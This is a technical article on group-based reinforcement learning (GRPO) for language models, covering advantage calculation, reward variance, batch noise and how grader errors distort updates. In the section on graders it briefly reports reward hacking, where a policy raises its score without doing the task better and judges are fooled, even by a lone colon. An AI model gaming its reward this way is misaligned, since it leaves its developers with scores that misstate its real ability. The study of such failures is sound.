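# Reward noise and reward variance in group-based reinforcement learning for language models

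## How group-based reinforcement learning turns rewards into updates

Group-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models on scored answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on an open reasoning model, made GRPO widely known. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, most open reasoning models are now trained with the same method.

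Graders make mistakes and groups are small, so every update mixes real information about which answers are better with noise from grading and sampling. Separating the two has become a research problem of its own, which starts with how a single update is calculated.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy or, where the model works as an agent over many turns, one full episode. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the policy might give, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the algorithm has to estimate from a sample which way to change the model's weights. The policy gradient makes that possible:

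∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y a rollout, r its reward, θ the model's weights and π_θ(y | x) the probability of the rollout under the policy. The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout more probable. The method samples a rollout and moves the weights in this direction in proportion to the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all answers into an average over sampled ones.

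The estimate is right on average but very noisy in any one sample. If a grader gives every answer either 100 or 101 points, each rollout, good or bad, gets an upward push of about 100 units. The one-point difference that matters shows up only after a very large number of these pushes have cancelled out. Subtracting 100.5 from every reward changes the pushes to plus or minus 0.5.

This subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities sum to one, so making some answers more probable must make others less probable, and the term ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Multiplying it by a constant still gives an average of zero. The constant, called a baseline, may differ from prompt to prompt but must not depend on the rollout it is subtracted from. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the best baseline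 is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, provided that the squared length of ∇ log π is uncorrelated with the reward. They justify this assumption by the practical success of algorithms that rely on it, which is weaker evidence than measuring the correlation. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, the signed weight that a rollout gets in the update.

### The group mean as baseline

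Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, gets its baseline from a value model. This is a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Shao and colleagues objected to its cost in memory and computation. They also noted that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes accurate predictions at every earlier token hard to learn. GRPO drops the value model. It samples G rollouts for each prompt, which together form a group, and takes their mean reward as the estimate of what the policy normally scores on that prompt. The advantage of rollout i is

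A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With one reward per answer, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. (Several later variants remove or replace the standard deviation.)

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that the group mean is a fairer baseline than a value model's estimate and takes less compute. All the rollouts in a group faced the same prompt, so its difficulty cancels out, whereas a value model has to estimate the difficulty and can be wrong. The group mean includes r_i, so it isn't independent of the rollout being scored, as a baseline is supposed to be. This is harmless because, as Zhou and colleagues show, using the mean of the other G − 1 rollouts would only multiply the result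 by G/(G − 1) before the division by the standard deviation. For a group of eight, that factor is 8/7, which a slight change in the learning rate can offset.

Take a group of eight in which one answer is correct and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G produces +2.47 and −0.35.) The seven small negative weights add up to exactly the size of the positive one, so half of all the weight in the group rests on a single grade. Other splits give:

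| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

Zhou and colleagues write the group's gradient as an average over all pairs of rollouts, leaving out the divisor and using the mean reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. Each pair contributes half the difference between its two rewards multiplied by the difference between its two ∇ log π terms, so pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, of which 16 have unequal rewards when four answers are correct and only 7 do when one is correct.

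### Groups that give no signal

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing training prompts, calls this a zero-variance group. Without the constant ε, the formula would give 0/0 for such a group, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero.

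Such groups are common. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the grader makes no mistakes, the chance that all G rollouts are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 43% at p = 0.9, and doubling the group to sixteen at p = 0.9 still leaves 19%. As a policy improves, it therefore produces more all-right groups on the prompts it has mastered, while groups on prompts far too hard for it stay all-wrong. Verma recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, split into all-right and all-wrong, because it can't be seen from the average reward alone. The advice comes from training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. About 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had written the order to stop the run before realising that the model was learning steadily on the remaining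 steps.

### From groups to a batch

One round of updates draws on a batch of N groups, from N different prompts. The algorithm multiplies each rollout's advantage by its ∇ log π term, averages within the group and then averages across groups:

g = (1/N) Σ_n (1/G) Σ_i A_(n,i) · ∇ log π_θ(y_(n,i) | x_n)

The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward count towards N but add nothing to the sum. If half the groups in a batch are like this, the average is half what it would be if the training code filtered them out.

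Batch shapes vary a good deal. *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 512 in all. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, reached the same total with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts, according to Cameron Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, who counts overly small batches among the most common mistakes in this kind of training. The choice matters because prompts and rollouts reduce different errors. Zhou and colleagues split the mean squared error of the batch gradient, again without the standard-deviation divisor, into three parts:

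- an error from which prompts happened to be in the batch, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N;
- an error from which answers the policy happened to sample, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(NG);
- an error from using an estimated group mean in place of the true expected reward, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(NG²).

With a fixed budget of N × G rollouts, where N is the number of prompts and G is the group size, larger groups mean fewer prompts. This increases the error from sampling prompts but reduces the error from estimating each group's mean reward, and the best group size lies between the extremes.

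Generating rollouts is the slowest stage of training because the model generates them one token at a time, so many runs take several gradient steps on the same rollouts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one to four steps per batch as common practice. *DeepSeek-R1* instead describes generating 8,192 rollouts at once and training on them in 16 portions, each used once. The policy had therefore been updated 15 times before it trained on the last portion.

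To correct for this drift, GRPO follows PPO and multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping sets the token's gradient to zero once this ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is 1, so clipping does not reduce the effect of a badly graded batch.

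Many implementations add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the model before this training began. The exact divergence is intractable for language models (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025), so GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens, multiplies the estimate by a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the objective. Shao and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. Lambert observes that many recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out.

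When a KL penalty is present, a zero-variance group can still change the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect by training on 190 math problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, which kept the policy near its reference, and the policy learned nothing new.

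### Where the rewards come from

These calculations use the grader's rewards as given. Reward noise is the difference between the reward the grader gives and the reward an error-free grader would give. For right-or-wrong rewards, two rates describe this noise. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it fails.

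Rule-based graders are programs, such as answer checkers, which extract the final answer to a mathematics problem and compare it with a reference, and unit tests, which run submitted code. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a checker that matches strings may not accept "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers are almost always right when they accept a mathematical answer, but that they accept only 86 to 93% of correct ones on average, and only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these wrong rejections to ordinary words mixed into the answer or the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that they become more frequent as the policy gets stronger. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a finite set of tests can miss bugs. When researchers expanded the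 tests of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%.

A reward model is a neural network trained to score the quality of an answer, typically from comparisons between pairs of answers. For *DeepSeek-R1*'s helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 such pairs. An earlier model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled to offset its bias towards one position. Because the scores are continuous, exact ties are rare, so a group of equally good answers still has some reward variance, all of it noise. The more serious risk is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its score without doing the task better. DeepSeek-AI had seen this in large-scale training, so it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In the final training stage, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400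 of 1,700 steps.

Model judges are general language models prompted to grade an answer using a reference or a written rubric. They can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but they tend to err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. *From Accuracy to Robustness* finds that model-based graders are more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but easier to hack once a policy trains against them. A good score on a fixed test set is therefore poor evidence that a judge will remain reliable in training.

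These tendencies do not always hold. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the kind of grader it is. In one calibration test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Unit tests can also be too strict. When a language model wrote replacement tests for a set of software-repair tasks, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

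## Separating useful reward variance from noise

Grading errors and real differences between answers both reach the training algorithm as spread in the rewards. This spread is usually measured by its variance, but "reward variance" can mean several things, and a high value is a good sign for only some of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses the term for the variance of rewards among a policy's answers to a single prompt. When this variance is too low, the training objective is nearly flat, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy more slowly than a less accurate one. The variance of all the rewards in a batch also depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. Inconsistent grading contributes to both variances.

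### Between prompts and within them

A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the variance of all rewards into two parts:

Var(r) = Var_x(μ_x) + E_x[Var(r | x)]

Here μ_x is the policy's expected reward on prompt x. The first term is the variance between prompts, which is large when some prompts are much easier than others. The second term is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same split to benchmark scores and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

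Subtracting each group's mean removes between-prompt variance, but subtracting the mean of the whole batch does not. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) points out that the batch mean is a biased estimate of a prompt's expected reward whenever prompts differ in expected reward. If the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10%, and the batch mean is 0.5, answers to the easy prompt receive an average advantage of +0.4 and answers to the hard one −0.4. This gap reflects the difficulty of the prompts rather than the quality of the answers.

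bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured the two parts during training. Their policy designs molecules. It starts from a fixed core structure, called a scaffold, and adds atoms and bonds, and software then predicts how useful the finished molecule would be. The scaffold plays the role of the prompt, and the measurements cover nine scaffolds per batch with 16 molecules each. In the second half of training, differences between scaffolds accounted for about 95% of the reward variance on a task that combined four drug-design scores. On two tasks with a single protein target, the figures were 86% and 71%. A little of this is arithmetic: subtracting the mean of 16 rewards removes about 6% of the variance even if all scaffolds are equally hard.

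Early in training, the between-scaffold share of reward variance dipped to about 10% on the single-target tasks and 50% on the combined one. Variance between scaffolds had hardly changed, but variance within them had risen to ten or twenty times its later level while the reward was improving fastest. None of this was random grading noise, because the scoring software always gives a molecule the same score. High within-prompt variance was a sign of fast learning here, although the measurements come from one run per task.

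Removing the between-scaffold part of the reward variance raised the average score and made the results more consistent. Over 23 objectives, training with group means reached an average score of 0.570, against 0.512 with one baseline for all scaffolds. The standard deviation across three ways of splitting the data was 0.004 instead of 0.072.

### How far a batch mean moves by chance

Group means protect the advantages from differences in prompt difficulty, but they do nothing for the average reward that engineers watch during training. Take a batch of 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, the shape used for Olmo 3. Suppose that the policy's success rate averages 0.5 over the pool of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from prompt to prompt, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The between-prompt variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The average within-prompt variance is the mean of p(1 − p), which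 is 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.09) = 0.16. The variance of the batch mean is then

0.09/64 + 0.16/512 = 0.00141 + 0.00031 = 0.00172

The square root of this variance is 0.041, so even with a frozen policy, a batch's average reward would typically differ from its true value by about 0.04. The choice of prompts accounts for 82% of the variance. The difference in average reward between two successive batches has a standard deviation of 0.059, so a rise or fall of 0.06 from one step to the next is unremarkable.

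Treating all 512 rewards as independent would give √(0.25/512), or 0.022, about half the correct figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against the same mistake in benchmark results, where several answers to one question are not independent draws. Other batch shapes give:

| Prompts × rollouts | Total rollouts | Standard deviation of batch mean | Share of variance from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
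| 32 × 16 | 512 | 0.056 | 90% |
| 64 × 8 | 512 | 0.041 | 82% |
| 64 × 16 | 1,024 | 0.040 | 90% |
| 128 × 4 | 512 | 0.032 | 69% |

Doubling the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 16 doubles the compute but barely reduces the noise in the group's average reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares batches of equal size at several points in training and finds that eight rollouts from each prompt give a noisier gradient than one rollout from each of eight times as many prompts. Group-based methods can't use a single rollout per prompt because they compute the baseline from a group of rollouts, so the paper estimates the baseline from the policy's internal activations instead.

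Evaluating on the same 64 prompts every time would cut the standard deviation in the example to 0.018. The curve would look much smoother, but Wang cautions that it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It shows the policy's performance on those 64 prompts, which may differ from its performance on the pool.

The observed group means also vary more than the prompts' true mean rewards, because each is an average of only a few rollouts. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the excess variance as σ²/G, where σ² is the within-prompt variance. In the example, the group means would have a variance of 0.09 + 0.16/8 = 0.11. Subtracting the excess corrects the estimate, but the result can be negative in a small batch, so EBPO's training algorithm uses the uncorrected variance.

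### Why batch variance adds nothing for right-or-wrong rewards

When every reward is 0 or 1, squaring a reward leaves it unchanged. The mean of the squared rewards is therefore the batch mean m, and the variance of the whole batch is

m − m² = m(1 − m)

With binary rewards, the mean reward exactly determines the pooled variance in every batch, whatever the prompts, the policy or the grader's errors, so logging both is redundant. The variance rises as a weak policy improves towards a 50% pass rate and falls as it improves further.

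Two batches of 64 groups show how much this figure leaves out. In the first, every group has four correct answers out of eight. In the second, 32 groups are all right and 32 are all wrong. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. In the first, all the variance lies within groups and every rollout has an advantage of +1 or −1. In the second, it all lies between groups and every advantage is zero. The average group reward variance distinguishes them at once, at 0.25 against 0. With k correct answers out of G, a group's standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the size of the learning signal in a GRPO step. (Rewards with partial credit, and scores from a reward model, do not obey the m(1 − m) identity, so their batch variance can carry information of its own.)

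### Real differences and reward noise

Measuring reward variance within groups removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but the result still mixes real differences between answers with reward noise. Suppose the policy answers one prompt correctly 90% of the time and the grader judges it perfectly. On a second prompt, the policy is always right, but the grader rejects a random tenth of its answers. Both prompts produce rewards that are 90% ones and 10% zeros, with a variance of 0.09. All of that variance is useful for the first prompt, but for the second it is all noise, and the update makes some correct answers less probable. It is impossible to distinguish the two cases from these rewards alone.

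Noise can also leave the reward variance unchanged. Suppose the policy is right half the time and the grader reverses a random tenth of its verdicts. Half the rewards are still ones, so the variance is still 0.25. The noise becomes visible only if the grader scores each answer many times. Correct answers then average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The variance of these averages is 0.16, and the variance of single grades around them is 0.09, so noise accounts for 36% of the total.

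*p1* (2026) separates useful variance from noise while training a model to write system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's question. It scores each system prompt on several sampled responses, which lets it estimate the variance from sampling and subtract it from the total. The remainder comes from real differences between system prompts. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the variance between system prompts was much larger than the variance between responses. In ten runs, each on a single competition problem, training improved scores more on problems where the choice of system prompt mattered more.

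The same subtraction works when a grader scores each answer repeatedly, and the noise from model judges can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses the scores that three judges gave to 141 safety items. Differences in the judges' overall severity made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. In group-based training, a judge's severity cancels out if the same judge grades the whole group, but differences in severity add noise to the rewards if different judges grade different rollouts.

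Grading the same response repeatedly reveals only inconsistent grading. If an answer checker always rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", the repeated grades will agree, and the calculation will treat the error as a real difference in quality. Detecting this kind of error requires checking the grades against a trusted reference.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "noise" in yet another sense, to mean chance variation in how many problems the policy solves. Each prompt contains three problems, and the reward is the share solved. The paper splits each group-centred advantage into a difference in underlying success probability and this chance variation, which would remain even if the grader made no errors. With N independent problems, its variance is at most 1/(4N), or 1/12 for three. The problems also share one limit on answer length, which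 can make their outcomes dependent, so that averaging over them reduces the variance less.

### The RAGEN-2 bound

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of reinforcement learning for agents, connect group reward variance to the quality of the gradient. For a prompt x with G rollouts, they prove that

SNR(x) ≤ √G · √RV(x) / σ(x)

RV(x) is the group reward variance and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the expected gradient divided by the root-mean-square error of its estimate from G rollouts.

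The proof compares the length of the expected gradient with the error in its estimate. The expected gradient is an average of advantages multiplied by ∇ log π terms, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most √RV times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π. Reward noise makes the estimate's root-mean-square error at least σ/√G times the same root-mean-square length. Dividing one limit by the other cancels this length and gives the bound.

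The bound assumes that each reward is the average reward for that answer plus zero-mean noise, with the same noise variance for every answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the rollouts are independent, the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, and the advantages are not divided by a standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the equal-variance assumption generally fails when the false-positive and false-negative rates differ. An answer checker that repeats the same mistakes has σ = 0 by this definition, so the bound sets no limit.

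A more serious weakness is that RV includes the noise variance. RV can never be smaller than σ², so the bound can never fall below √G, however bad the grader. A small change fixes this. Noise that averages zero contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so the first step of the proof also works with the variance of the answers' average rewards in place of RV. For a group of eight, with a policy that is right half the time and a grader that reverses verdicts at random, the two versions give:

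| Verdicts reversed | Group reward variance | RAGEN-2 bound on SNR | Bound using real differences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the grader assigns rewards by coin toss, so there is nothing to learn, yet the group reward variance is as high as it can be.

Wang and colleagues also show that when the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the minimum mean squared error of the gradient estimate is proportional to σ²/RV. With a noise variance σ² of 0.01, that ratio is 0.04 for a prompt with RV = 0.25 and 0.5 for one with RV = 0.02. For a single prompt, the division does no harm because it enlarges the signal and the error equally. It becomes a problem when the batch averages over prompts, because it gives more weight to those whose small variance is mostly noise.

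### Training on high-variance prompts

Low-variance prompts may actively harm training, according to Wang and colleagues. When rewards within a group barely differ, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that encourages varied output) still act at full strength. Over time they push the policy towards reasoning that looks varied but ignores the prompt. In their measurements, the part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with group reward variance, while the part from these two terms stayed flat.

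Their remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by group reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total. They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model with 8 prompts and 16 rollouts each. The tasks were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, and two kinds of mathematics problem. Peak success rates, in percent, changed as follows:

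| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

DAPO is a GRPO variant that already filters out some groups, and Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. The largest average gain, 6.9 points, is for PPO, which uses a value model. The four GRPO results average +2.4 points, although the paper lists +3.7. Most of the benefit comes from Sokoban, but its size there is uncertain because other comparisons in the paper with the same model and game show rises from 15.6% to 23.6% and from 17% to 38%, and the tables give no error bars.

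To test whether variance was the cause, Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban policies, each on one quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. From the highest quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The large drop is between the second and third quarters, where variance falls from at least 1.5 to at most 0.2. This is good evidence that policies learn little from prompts with almost no variance, but weak evidence that raising variance further helps. Low-variance prompts may not be the whole problem, however. Training on the higher-variance half of the prompts gave 44% and training on the lower-variance half gave 29%, but training on all of them gave only 17%. If low-variance prompts were the whole problem, training on them alone should have given the lowest rate.

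Filtering also leaves fewer groups to average over. If all groups are equally noisy, dropping half of them doubles the mean squared error of the gradient. Spreading the rollouts over more prompts can work as well as filtering. With 128 prompts and one rollout each, the unfiltered Sokoban policy reached 23.6%, the same as the filtered policy with 8 prompts and 16 rollouts each.

To test what happens when chance produces the variance, Wang and colleagues raised the randomness of movement in FrozenLake from 0 to 100%. Filtering had a clear advantage up to 50% but none at 80% and above, where a prompt's high variance often came only from differences in luck between rollouts. Filtering also needs prompts that differ in reward variance. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of group reward variance across prompts was larger than its mean, and filtering raised performance by 3.2 and 4.6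 points. In a FrozenLake setting with GRPO, the standard deviation was only a third of the mean, and filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Wang and colleagues propose this ratio as a low-compute check before training, though three settings are too few to fix a threshold.

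## How grading errors distort an update

Each rollout's advantage depends on all the rewards in its group, so a single wrong grade changes the weight of every rollout in that group. The effect is most striking when an error-free grader would have produced no update.

### One wrong grade in a uniform group

Suppose a prompt is too hard for the policy, and all eight rollouts are wrong. An error-free grader gives eight zeros, and the group has no effect. A grader that passes each wrong answer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, passes at least one of the eight with probability

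1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

When a grader wrongly passes any of eight incorrect rollouts, it usually passes exactly one. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same values as if one answer were correct. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with mixed rewards a mean squared advantage of 1, so this update, which is entirely noise, is as large as one based on a correct answer.

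Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers. The policy cannot solve half of the prompts and solves the other half 50% of the time. About 11 of the 32 groups for the unsolvable prompts will contain a false positive, so roughly a quarter of the groups that contribute to the update contribute only noise. Dropping zero-variance groups does not remove them, because the false positive gives them variance. Increasing the group size to 16 raises the chance of at least one false positive in an unsolvable group from 34% to 56%, and a lone rewarded answer then gets an advantage of +3.87.

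False negatives similarly distort updates on prompts that the policy has mastered. If all eight answers are right and the grader rejects a random 10% of correct answers, 57% of such groups contain at least one rejection, and a lone rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65. False negatives can also remove the learning signal from a group. When the grader rejects the only correct answer, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that answer.

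A lucky guess affects the update in the same way as a false positive. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems by the form of their answers. In 24% of the problems, the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10, and a random guess in that range is correct 4.8% of the time. Eight such guesses produce a mixed group in 32% of cases. The paper classes 56% of the problems as guessable, but these include a large category in which a guess succeeds only 0.5% of the time. Whether a lucky guess counts as a grading error depends on what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning.

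Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify differences that the designer meant to be minor. Some rewards add a small term for length or format to the main term for correctness. *EFRame*, a 2025 paper on a training framework that filters and replays rollouts, notes that when every answer in a group is wrong, only the small term can differ. Eight wrong answers whose length bonuses differ by no more than 0.01 then get advantages as large as those in a group split between right and wrong. *EFRame* uses right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible for this reason.

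### The shrinking gap between right and wrong answers

In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, random errors bring the two kinds closer together. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and let FPR and FNR be the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. A correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

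J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. The mean reward on the prompt is q = FPR + J·p, and since rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation. The average advantage of correct answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by

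J/σ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap as part of RLVεR, their theory of training with noisy graders. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, errors shrink the gap by exactly the factor J. With the division, the loss also depends on how hard the prompt is. For a grader with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7, and the gap changes as follows:

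| Policy's success rate | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with the noisy grader | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

Grading errors shrink the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers more on hard and easy prompts than on prompts of medium difficulty. With a perfect grader, rewards on hard and easy prompts have little spread, so dividing by the spread enlarges the gap. Errors add spread, which undoes much of that enlargement.

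To see where training leads, Rad and colleagues simplify the policy to a choice between one right and one wrong answer. With learning rate η, its success probability then changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the policy gradient, and the other comes from converting a change in the model's internal scores into a change in probability. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of the update. The policy's accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts without direction when J is zero, and falls steadily when J is negative. If the policy never finds the right answer, its accuracy stays at zero under any grader.

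Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Under their own equations, the slowdown is greater late in training. With a perfect grader, σ approaches zero as the policy nears perfection, so dividing by σ keeps enlarging the updates and the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t². False negatives keep σ above zero, and the error rate falls only as 1/t. Cutting the error rate to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by ten, compared with about three for a perfect grader. With a KL penalty, noise also changes the outcome, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that point is further from perfection when J is small.

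They tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems with groups of eight, no KL penalty and random errors added to the unit-test verdicts. The model started at 12.8% accuracy on separate validation problems. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
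| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the final outcome is untested, because training stopped before the noisy runs could catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, pushing J down further.

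The two graders with J = 0.3 led to different results, so J alone does not determine the outcome. Rad and colleagues connect the better result under false negatives to their late-stage rates, but those rates favour the grader without false negatives, which did worse. The gap formula explains the result better. At a success rate of 13%, J/σ is 1.55 for the grader that rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.68 for the one that passes 70% of wrong answers, because the false positives add far more spread. The formula assumes a very large group. For groups of eight, many of which have no variance under the strict grader, an exact calculation gives 0.75 and 0.60, a smaller difference in the same direction.

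One well-known result seems to contradict the prediction for J = 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Clipping may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares random rewards with inverted ones, which give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones (J = −1). Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of contamination. The cause is still disputed, but a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a grader's J is positive.

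### One extreme score flattens the rest

A reward model can mistakenly give a score far outside the usual range, which a right-or-wrong grader cannot do. Suppose eight answers deserve scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.87. If the reward model gives the worst answer 42 instead of 2, the mean rises to 10 and the standard deviation to 12.19.

| Deserved score | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage after the error |
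|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.60 | +2.63 |
| 3 | −1.07 | −0.57 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.49 |
| 5 (two answers) | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| 6 | +0.53 | −0.33 |
| 7 | +1.07 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.60 | −0.16 |

The update now makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely. The distance between the answers that deserve 3 and 8 has shrunk from 2.67 to 0.41, so the update hardly separates them. If the faulty score were 402, the distance would be 0.04.

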